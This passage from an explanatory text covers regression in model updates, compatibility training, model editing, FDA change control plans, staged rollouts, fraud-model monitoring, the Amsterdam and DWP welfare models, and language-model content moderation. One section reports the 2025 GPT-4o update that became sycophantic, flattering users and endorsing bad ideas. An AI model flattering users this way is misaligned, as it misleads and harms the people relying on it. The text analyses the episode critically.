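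Negative flips occur even when nobody intends to change anything. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

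*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same in language software. The researchers retrained BERT, an early language model, on seven tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. In one update to a larger model, negative flips were about eight times the gain in accuracy. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured updates between released versions of open language models.

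| Update | Test | Accuracy | Negative flips, % of all cases | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image classifier, trained again | Object recognition | 69.8% → 69.7% | 6.4% | Yan and colleagues |
| BERT, new random seed | Seven language tasks | 84.6% → 84.1% | 4.3% | Xie and colleagues |
| BERT to a larger BERT | The same seven | 84.6% → 86.1% | 4.6% | Xie and colleagues |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Choosing how a text continues | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
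| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | The same | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple-choice exam | 41.5% → 43.6% | 12.2% | Sheng and Lu |

Sheng and Lu themselves report the last rate as 29.3%, because they divide by the 1,245 questions that the old model got right. Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Some of those 1,245 answers were probably lucky guesses, which any new model would lose, so the exam may exaggerate the problem. On school arithmetic, where the old model was far more accurate, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 right answers.

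A model can't have more negative flips than errors, so one that is 98% accurate has a negative flip rate of at most 2%. All the models in the table are small or old by current standards, and stronger ones would make fewer errors on the same tests. But new errors can still make up a large share of the remaining errors. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that up to 3 in 10 test errors after an update were new.

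New errors are hard to spot without the right answers. According to *ELODI* (2022), they include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence, so rechecking borderline cases isn't enough. Sheng and Lu tried to predict new errors from the new model's confidence. On the multiple-choice exam, this worked well (AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85) among questions the old model had answered correctly. But in live use nobody knows which questions those are, and across all questions the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than guessing.

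### Training a model to keep its right answers

An operator can train the new model to imitate the old one, but ordinary imitation preserves the old model's mistakes too. Yan and colleagues therefore added a penalty that weighs more heavily on examples the old model got right:

penalty = Σ [α + β × (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] × (distance between the two models' outputs)

The penalty applies α to every training example and β only to those the old model got right. It cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving more weight to the examples the old model got right, without imitating its outputs, reduced negative flips only to 5.72%.

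*Ensembles* produce even fewer negative flips when the type of model stays the same. An ensemble trains several models and combines their answers, which averages out some of the random variation between training runs. In the same experiment, replacing one ensemble with another produced only 1.70% negative flips and fewer errors overall. But the ensemble needed 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, which Yan and colleagues considered impractical for large-scale use. *ELODI* describes an attempt to get the same benefit while running only a single model.

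Which method works better seems to depend on how much the model changes. When Xie and colleagues retrained the same BERT model, imitation reduced the average rate from 4.31% to 2.99%, and an ensemble of five reduced it to 1.90%. When they moved to the larger BERT, imitation did better, with a rate of 2.91% against the ensemble's 3.63%.

For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on to the new model, called a compatibility adapter. During training, they push the adapted model towards the old model wherever it predicts the wrong next word, and towards the new one elsewhere. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips by about 40%. Accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, so some of the reduction may come from the adapted model being more accurate overall. The method helped much less when the versions differed greatly. In one mathematics test where the old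 model was only 3.4% accurate, the adapter lowered accuracy by 3 points and barely reduced negative flips. They also warn that the adapter could pass on the old model's biases.

Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the riskiest cases. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of cases in three updates, choosing the warning signal after seeing the results. Using the old model repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips, but accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points, because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one had right.

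None of these methods brings the rate to zero, so the lender still has to decide which new errors it can accept. A single limit on the flip rate treats all these errors alike. For the pneumonia tool, it is worse if the new version wrongly rates one severely ill patient low-risk than if it keeps many healthy patients in hospital. The hospital should therefore count new errors separately by how much harm they could do, and have a doctor review the worst.

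### Patching a model directly

A programmer who finds one wrong rule can fix it without changing the others. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is *model editing*, which calculates new values for some of the network's parameters instead of retraining it.

Part of a network multiplies a list of numbers k by a table of weights W. Suppose that for one input k* the result should be v*, but the network gives Wk*. The smallest change to W that corrects this is

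new W = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. For any other input k, the output then changes by

(v* − Wk*) × (k* · k) / (k* · k*)

The last fraction measures how much k overlaps with k*. If it is 0.3, k receives 30% of a correction meant for k*. Only inputs with no overlap are unaffected. ROME, a 2022 method for changing facts in language models, uses a version of this formula that accounts for typical inputs to limit changes to other inputs' outputs.

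Tests on language models found two kinds of side effect. An edit often fails to carry over to facts that follow from it. A model edited to say that a company has a new chief executive may still name the old one when asked who runs the firm that makes one of the company's phones. Edits can also damage unrelated abilities, especially when they accumulate. In 2024 researchers found that even a single edit with the ROME method could sometimes badly damage a model, though later work traced these sudden failures to a flaw in the method's code.

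These experiments used older models, and newer methods may do less damage. But an edited network still needs the full set of regression tests, because it has no term that someone could change alone, the way they could change the asthma term in the readable pneumonia model. If a network keeps making one serious mistake, adding a rule outside the network to catch that case is safer than editing the network.

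### Changes approved in advance

US medical device law complicates frequent retraining. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission.

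A 2022 law created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes its future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

- A description of modifications, which lists the specific changes and the performance each must reach.
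- A modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the passing results fixed in advance.
- An impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol deals with those risks.

One of the invented examples in the guidance's December 2024 version is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays and moves the suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer's plan is to catch more misplaced tubes by retraining the software on new images, and to support more types of X-ray machine. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers for the targets, but suppose the software catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan's target is 90%.

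The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. The model reaches 90%, and its performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to that on the old ones. The manufacturer updates the labelling, records the change and releases the new version without another submission.

Next, the manufacturer uses the same images to train a model that detects collapsed lungs. This model is just as accurate, but the plan did not mention collapsed lungs, so the manufacturer has to apply again. A manufacturer also has to follow the protocol when making a change that the plan lists. In another FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model, which its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it too needs a new submission.

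The plan restores what a rule edit always had, a written statement of the change that someone approves before it happens. But the targets in the X-ray example would allow many negative flips. If the old version catches 850 of 1,000 misplaced tubes and the new one catches 900, the new one could still miss 40 that the old one caught. The FDA comes close to addressing this issue in an appendix, where it asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. It also asks about criteria for going back to an earlier version.

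Another useful safeguard, from an example about patient monitors, is to require each retrained version to stay within a set margin of the original device, so that small losses can't add up. If each version could instead be one percentage point worse than the previous one, five updates could lower performance by five points.

Few manufacturers have such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They searched FDA databases for four elements of each plan: the list of modifications, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. All four were public for 72% of the 43 plans. A missing element could still be in the confidential submission, but a hospital that buys the device can't check.

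Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models, and the 5.4% figure doesn't show how many.

### Releasing a new version in stages

Tests on past cases can't reveal everything, so operators usually introduce a new model gradually. For the lender, the sequence could look like this:

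1. Save the training data, code, model, threshold and software settings together as one version. The old 10% threshold may approve a different share of applicants under the new model, so restoring the old model without its own threshold would not restore its decisions.
2. Run both models in parallel. The new one scores every application, but only the old one decides. A loan officer reads a sample of the applications on which they disagree.
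3. Let the new model decide for a small share of applicants, chosen at random so that they are comparable with the rest.
4. Write down in advance which results will trigger a return to the old version, and who can order it at short notice.

The rollback conditions have to allow for chance variation. Suppose the lender gets 10,000 applications a week, approves 60%, and gives the new model 5% of them. Among those 500 applicants, the approval rate will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. A trigger at 2 points would cause frequent false alarms, while one at 7 points would cause almost none. To detect smaller changes, the lender has to wait longer or use a larger share.

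A small release can also miss rare failures. If the new model makes a serious mistake for 1 in 1,000 applicants, there is a 61% chance (0.999^500) that it makes none among the first 500. Defaults also appear too late to be used as a rollback condition in the first weeks.

The saved version of a frozen model still gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but the inputs may have changed in the meantime, as the drug code did in Boston. A rollback also doesn't reverse the decisions the new version has made.

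### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

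OpenAI explained in May that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update in stages. Its scores on standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the test scores and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

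A larger trial with the same measurements would probably not have helped, because people often like flattery. A rollback condition based on user ratings would have had the same weakness. The lender would make a similar mistake if it judged a new model by how many applicants were happy with the result, since a model that approved everyone would score very well.

Two simpler safeguards would have been more useful. One is a behavioural test for the missing requirement, such as checking that the model assesses a business plan the same way whether or not the user claims to have written it. The other is letting the expert testers block a release. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when the quantitative results are good. The damage was limited mainly because the old version was still available.

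### Which evidence survives a change

After editing its debt limit, the lender needed to rerun only a handful of tests. Rerunning every test after each change to a learned model takes a lot of resources, so teams reuse old results where they can.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, worked out when this is safe. An old result can stand in for a new one if four conditions hold:

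- The team has listed everything that can change the result, including data, code and settings.
- Each item on the list has a digest, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that any change shows up.
- The check always gives the same result for the same inputs, or the team applies the same statistical rule to old and new results.
- The software that permits a release verifies all this itself and doesn't rely on whoever chose which checks to rerun.

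Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 recorded changes in 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that reruns a step only when something on the step's list of dependencies has changed. Reusing earlier results avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of the changes, DVC would have reused a step's results even though its code or settings had changed, because the list was incomplete. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. The steps that evaluate a model, and so produce the evidence, were most at risk.

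In a sample of 40 such cases, 36 involved a real gap in the list, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result. This suggests about 1.2% of all changes left a materially outdated result in place. Many of the projects were coursework or personal experiments, so the rate in banks and hospitals could be quite different.

One of them, though, was a working public system, the home valuation software published by the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 someone corrected one line in the script that measures the fairness of the valuations. The script wasn't listed as a dependency of its own step, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. The maintainers added the missing scripts that August, and the replay found no outdated results in the next 141 changes.

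Software can fill most of these gaps by tracing which files each program imports. This cut the 3.3% to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of the work. Rerunning a random 10% of the reused steps and filling any gaps that exposed removed at most 22% of the problem.

The same reasoning applies to the evidence for the pneumonia tool. Suppose the hospital retrains it on newer records but keeps the same requirements and threshold.

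| Existing evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Emergency doctors reviewed the written requirements | Still valid |
| Two doctors found no errors in 299 recorded outcomes | Valid for the old records; the new ones need their own sample |
| The asthma constraint covers every patient | Valid if someone confirms that the new training run used it |
| The installed software handled old cases correctly | Staff have to run the cases again |
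| No deaths among 299 low-risk patients who went home | Partly valid |

Instead of repeating the whole home trial, the hospital can score the 299 patients again with the new version, as long as it kept them out of the training data. Suppose the new version also rates 285 of them low-risk. None of those 285 died, which rules out a death rate above about 1.1% for patients whom both versions consider safe to send home. The trial contains no evidence about patients whom only the new version rates low-risk, because the old version kept them in hospital. A doctor should keep deciding whether to send those patients home until the hospital has followed enough of them there.

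## Watching a fraud model in use

Thieves and money launderers change their methods, so a bank has to keep checking its fraud model after releasing it. Banks already had a routine for checking hand-coded rules after release.

### Tuning one rule

Suppose a bank's software raises a money-laundering alert when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a week. Analysts count the alerts and how many of them exposed something suspicious. Then they investigate a sample of customers who only just triggered an alert (*above-the-line testing*) and a sample who only just avoided one (*below-the-line testing*).

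| Weekly cash deposits | Customers | Sampled | Suspicious in sample | Estimate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 to $10,000 (no alert) | 300 | 100 | 4 | 12 |
| $10,000 to $11,000 (alert) | 150 | 100 | 2 | 3 |

If the bank lowers the limit to $9,000, it gets 300 more alerts and finds about 12 more suspicious customers. If it raises the limit to $11,000, it gets 150 fewer alerts and finds about 3 fewer suspicious customers. The suspicious share is higher below the limit than above it, which could mean that launderers know the limit and stay under it. The samples are small, so the 12 could easily be 5 or 25. Still, a manager can make a decision from these few numbers and write down the reason.

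The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* suggests such tests for institutions with large transaction volumes. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, found them in common use when it reviewed local banks (*Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems*, 2024). It also rebuilt the banks' rules from their written specifications, ran them and compared the alerts with those from the real systems. Most of the rules worked as intended. Some banks also checked regularly that their rules covered the laundering risks of each product they sold.

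A bank can also sample above and below a model's score threshold to estimate how many cases a lower threshold would add. However, the customers in the $9,000 to $10,000 band share a behaviour that an investigator can name, while customers just below a score of 0.8 may share only the score. One might have a new account, another might send large transfers abroad, and a third might make many small cash deposits. If the bank lowers the threshold, it can't easily say which laundering methods it now covers. After retraining, different customers fall just below the threshold, so the bank has to draw new samples.

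A laundering method unlike anything in the training data might get a score of 0.05, far below the band that the analysts sample. Rules can miss a new method too, but a reviewer can read them and notice that none covers it. The score does make it harder for a launderer to stay just under a limit, because it combines dozens of inputs.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To measure how well a model works, a bank needs to know which payments were really fraudulent. Suppose it handles a million card payments in a month, with these results:

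| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Let through | 400 | 997,600 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model caught 60% of the fraud, but the bank can't calculate this because it doesn't know which of the payments the model allowed were fraudulent. If it counts only the 2,000 payments it investigated, it knows of 600 frauds, all of which the model blocked, so the model appears to catch 100%. The same count makes the overall error rate look too high. Of the 2,000 investigated decisions, 1,400 (70%) were mistakes, while across all million payments the model made 1,800 mistakes (0.18%).

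The bank learns some of the missing outcomes later, when cardholders read their statements and complain. Suppose 100 of the 400 missed frauds are reported within a month and 300 within six months. The apparent catch rate then falls from 86% to 67%, although the model hasn't changed. To compare two months fairly, the bank has to allow the same time for complaints about each. Money laundering often has no victim to complain, so many missed cases are never discovered.

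A blocked payment never leads to a loss, so the bank can't learn from later events whether the payment was fraudulent. The bank can ask the cardholder, but some cardholders don't reply, and counting their silence as fraud would repeat the mistake in Michigan's MiDAS system.

Thieves also adapt, and may have switched to a new method by the time the bank has enough confirmed cases of the old one to retrain its model.

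A model retrained only on investigated payments would greatly overestimate the probability of fraud in ordinary payments, because 30% of investigated payments in this example are fraudulent, compared with 0.1% of all payments. Its training data would also omit the 400 frauds that the previous model missed.

True outcomes are often missing, so operators watch for *drift*, which occurs when the inputs, or their relation to the outcome, change over time in a way that makes earlier evidence about a model less applicable. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes changes in inputs and predictions as common substitutes for measured accuracy.

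### The population stability index

Lenders have long had the same problem, because defaults are slow to appear. While it waits, a lender can check whether its customers still resemble those in the data used to build the model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The usual measure is the *population stability index*. The lender divides customers into groups, for example by income, and calculates

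PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q)

where q is a group's share of customers when the developers built the model, P is its share now, and the sum runs over all groups. If a 50/50 split between two groups has moved to 60/40, the index is

(0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. A 50/50 split would have to shift to about 66/34 to pass 0.1 and to about 74/26 to pass 0.25.

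These cut-offs have little statistical basis. They ignore the number of customers, even though the index varies more in small samples. With ten equal groups and 100 current customers, the index exceeds 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift with an average index above 0.25, yet 27.5% of the simulated samples fell below that cut-off. An ordinary significance test isn't an easy replacement because, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, with banks' huge samples it can detect differences too small to matter.

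For a fraud team, the bigger problem is that serious failures can leave the index almost unchanged:

- Fraud is rare. If a suspicious type of payment triples from 0.1% to 0.3% of all payments, the index rises by only 0.002.
- The link between inputs and fraud can change while the inputs stay the same. Thieves might start buying groceries instead of electronics, in amounts that look like anyone's weekly shop.
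- Each input can keep its distribution while the combinations change. New accounts and foreign payments might both be as common as before, but now occur together.
- Two shifts can cancel out. If one input raises scores and another lowers them, a bank that monitors only the overall score may notice nothing.

The index can also rise when nothing important has happened. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit file for marketing. Everyone then has an extra inquiry on file, so a model that counts inquiries rates everyone as riskier, though nobody's real risk has changed.

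This makes broken data feeds easier to detect. HKMA mentions a few banks that failed to account for critical data when they changed their core systems, which can leave long gaps in monitoring. If a field that was almost always filled suddenly arrives empty, its index will be far above 0.25.

### Rival models and random samples

A bank can learn more by running a second model alongside the current one. Suppose each flags 2,000 payments, and 1,500 of these are the same. To compare the models, investigators need to check only the 500 payments that each flagged alone. If 50 of the current model's 500 are fraudulent and 90 of the second model's are, the second model catches 40 more frauds with the same number of alerts. The bank can conclude this without knowing how much fraud there was in total. But if both models learned from the same investigated cases, they may miss the same frauds.

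Finding the model's false alarms requires a random sample. The bank could let through 100 of the 2,000 blocked payments, chosen at random, and wait for complaints of fraud. In the example, about 30 of the 100 would turn out to be fraudulent, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points, and the bank would have to cover the losses. If letting the payments through could do too much harm, the bank can send the sample to independent reviewers instead.

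Missed fraud is harder to estimate because it is rare among the payments let through. A random sample of 5,000 of these 998,000 payments would contain two frauds on average, and about one time in seven it would contain none. The bank can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from payments with high scores. Suppose the 10,000 payments just below the threshold contain 200 of the 400 missed frauds. If the bank reviewed a random 2,500 of them, it would find about 50 frauds, and could multiply by four to estimate the total among the 10,000.

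The other 200 frauds are among the 988,000 payments with lower scores, and a sample of 2,500 of those payments would probably contain one fraud or none. Some of these frauds may well use new methods, so the bank should keep taking this sample, even though it may need many months of results to learn anything.

### Rules and models compared in practice

Little public evidence compares rules with learned models in payments and money-laundering detection. HKMA reports that some banks significantly reduced inefficiencies with machine learning and other tools, but it gives no before-and-after detection rates. European banks told the ECB about higher accuracy and fewer false alarms, but they were describing their own systems. Banks also have a reason not to publish detailed results, since criminals could read them.

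One Hong Kong bank kept its rules and used a model to sort the alerts they raised. Staff reviewed the high-risk alerts. The software closed the low-risk ones, and staff checked a sample of those. The bank tracked the percentage of alerts that the system had closed wrongly. This is a relatively safe way to introduce a model, because the rules still determine which transactions can raise an alert. For the same reason, the model can't detect a launderer whom the rules miss.

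For a fair comparison, a bank would run its rules and its model on the same payments and allow each the same number of alerts. Investigators would check all the alerts without knowing which system had raised them, and would also check a random sample of the remaining payments.

More detailed results are available for public benefits, where journalists and parliaments have pressed for them.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

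Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so being wrongly flagged is harmful. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses results that the city provided.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model like the later one for pneumonia. It used 15 inputs, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background. The first version produced these results:

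| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant, but the model flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that it also wrongly flagged a larger share of them. When groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, a city generally can't equalise all these rates at once. Amsterdam chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

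Amsterdam weighted the training cases differently depending on nationality and outcome, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. Before the live pilot's results were in, the city wrote in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did.

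In the pilot, from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. The city shelved the model that November.

The excess flags probably came from the training data. The city had trained the model on past investigations, and more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Suppose that 7% of applications really deserve investigation, that half the training cases did, and that the training cases were otherwise typical. The model's threshold of 0.56 would then correspond to a true probability of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports concludes that a higher threshold could have fixed the number of flags, but has no simple explanation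 for the reversed bias. Anyone could read the model's 15 inputs and their effects, but that did not reveal the problem before the pilot.

In the pilot, the model also fully replaced the manual process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

### Britain's benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. People can get an advance before their first payment. DWP has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The model refers high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay.

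DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes two good safeguards in the monitoring. Staff also receive a random sample of low-risk requests, which can reveal fraud the model missed. They don't see the risk score, and nobody tells them that a referral came from the model, so they have less reason to assume the applicant is guilty.

Staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a stratified random sample, which combines random samples of high- and low-risk requests. The model therefore does better than chance, but the ratio doesn't show what share of high-risk requests are fraudulent. That share would be 2.9% if 1% of the comparison sample were fraudulent, and 58% if 20% were.

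DWP also compared groups. A referral counts as correct if staff refused to pay, which is a judgement and not proof of fraud.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45 to 54 | aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
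| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| People reporting an illness | people reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are the most worrying, because the model referred them much more often and was right less often. (People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but made up only 0.1% of the data.)

The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals and was about as accurate for both groups, so wrong referrals were at least 2.27 times as common among non-UK nationals. This is unfair by the measure Amsterdam chose. DWP gave the IMA, a body that monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK, evidence that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026), so other inputs presumably correlate with it.

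DWP decided to retrain the model but keep using it in the meantime, because a person decides every referral and the median delay for referred requests that staff approved was one day. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 had already found differences by age and nationality. DWP committed to publishing such analyses after criticism from a parliamentary committee, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

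The direct savings are small. A letter to that committee from DWP's most senior official, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), puts them at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, and instead infers a range from its wider statistics. That range was £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve the problem since an earlier estimate, but it also introduced other controls, and the model's effect can't be separated from theirs using these wide ranges.

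In October 2026, a member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld and how the rates differed between groups. DWP gave none of these figures and replied that it doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). A month later, DWP was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff are again supposed to make every decision.

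### Acting on a warning

Monitoring helps only if somebody has to act on what it finds. In its public transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP commits to retraining the model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups. The record doesn't define a significant fall or set a deadline. The Hong Kong banks generally reviewed their monitoring systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also reviewed them after events such as a surge in alerts. At one bank, a committee approved each proposed change and recorded its reasons.

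The bank with a million card payments a month could agree on a plan like this before release:

| Trigger | Fallback | Who decides what to do next | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An important input stops arriving | Switch to the old rules | Engineer on duty | 15 minutes |
| Blocked payments double within an hour | Staff check each block with the cardholder | Fraud manager on duty | 1 hour |
| The stability index for an input passes 0.25 | None; the model keeps running | Analyst, after finding the cause | 1 week |
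| Random samples suggest that the catch rate has fallen below 50% | Add a temporary rule against any new method found | Owner of the model | 2 weeks |
| Wrong blocks in one group exceed the agreed limit | Staff review borderline blocks in every group | Oversight committee | 1 month |

A rise in the stability index doesn't trigger an automatic fallback, because the index often rises for harmless reasons. Retraining shouldn't be automatic either. If an input has stopped arriving, a model trained on the new data would learn to do without it, and the fault might go unnoticed.

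Someone also has to maintain the old rules. If nobody has updated or tested them for two years, they may miss most current fraud or block so many genuine payments that staff can't cope. The bank can run the rules in the background and compare their alerts with the model's, which also checks the model against a system that wasn't built from the same cases.

For each warning, including those that staff dismissed, the bank should record the measurement, the model version, who responded, what they did and how it turned out. After a year, the bank can use the record to tune the triggers, much as it tuned the $10,000 limit, by checking which warnings pointed to a real problem and which problems arose when the measurement was just below a trigger.

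## Applying written policies with language models in content moderation

Online platforms have to keep up with changes in both the posts and the policy, whereas a bank's definition of fraud stays much the same even as thieves change their methods. Platform policies are also long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's.

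A written policy might include a rule that bans threats of violence against a person but allows posts that quote a threat in order to report or condemn it. A platform can apply this rule with four kinds of software.

### One policy line in four systems

A keyword list with phrases such as "kill you" catches "I'm going to kill you", but also "He wrote 'I'm going to kill you' and the police did nothing". It misses "Enjoy Friday, it will be your last". Staff could exempt anything inside quotation marks, but then people could put their threats in quotation marks.

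Matching software compares each new post with items that staff have already judged to break the policy, usually by comparing short digital fingerprints. This works well for copies of a known video, but the fingerprint also matches when a news programme posts the video to report on it.

A trained classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled according to the policy. It can recognise the threat about Friday if the training posts include enough veiled threats. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier is never given the policy itself. It has to infer the policy from the labels.

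A language model can receive the policy line in its prompt, next to the post, and answer "remove" or "allow".

| System | Where the policy is | How staff would add the exception for quotations | What a decision traces back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | In a list of phrases | Write a rule about quotation marks | The phrase that matched |
| Matching | In a store of past decisions | Recheck the stored items; the software still can't tell a report from a threat | The earlier item, and whoever judged it |
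| Trained classifier | In the labels on the training posts | Relabel posts and retrain | A score |
| Language model | In the prompt | Add a sentence | The policy text, the post and the model's answer |

The keyword list's decisions are the easiest to trace, but they follow the policy least accurately. Anyone can see why it removed the post about the police, and that the removal was wrong.

### The policy becomes readable again

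With a language model, the software again directly uses the text that staff write, which they can change in an afternoon.

OpenAI described this way of working in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023). Policy experts pick and label a small number of example posts. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same posts without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy, clarify the wording and try again. OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

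The loop is useful even if people make the final decisions, because it exposes unclear wording in the policy. Suppose GPT-4 allows a post that quotes a threat approvingly. The experts may realise that the phrase "in order to report or condemn it" doesn't cover someone who repeats a threat as a joke, and that they haven't agreed what should happen to such a post.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models it trained to read a policy and classify content under it. A platform can run them on its own computers with any policy it chooses. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and says that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

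Because of that cost, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find content worth checking, and only then applies the model that reads the policy. If a platform does the same and later extends its policy to a new kind of threat, the small classifier may not pass those posts on, and the policy change would not affect them until someone retrained the classifier. In 2023, OpenAI suggested another shortcut, which is to train a small model on GPT-4's decisions. This is cheaper to run, but the small model again learns from labels instead of reading the policy.

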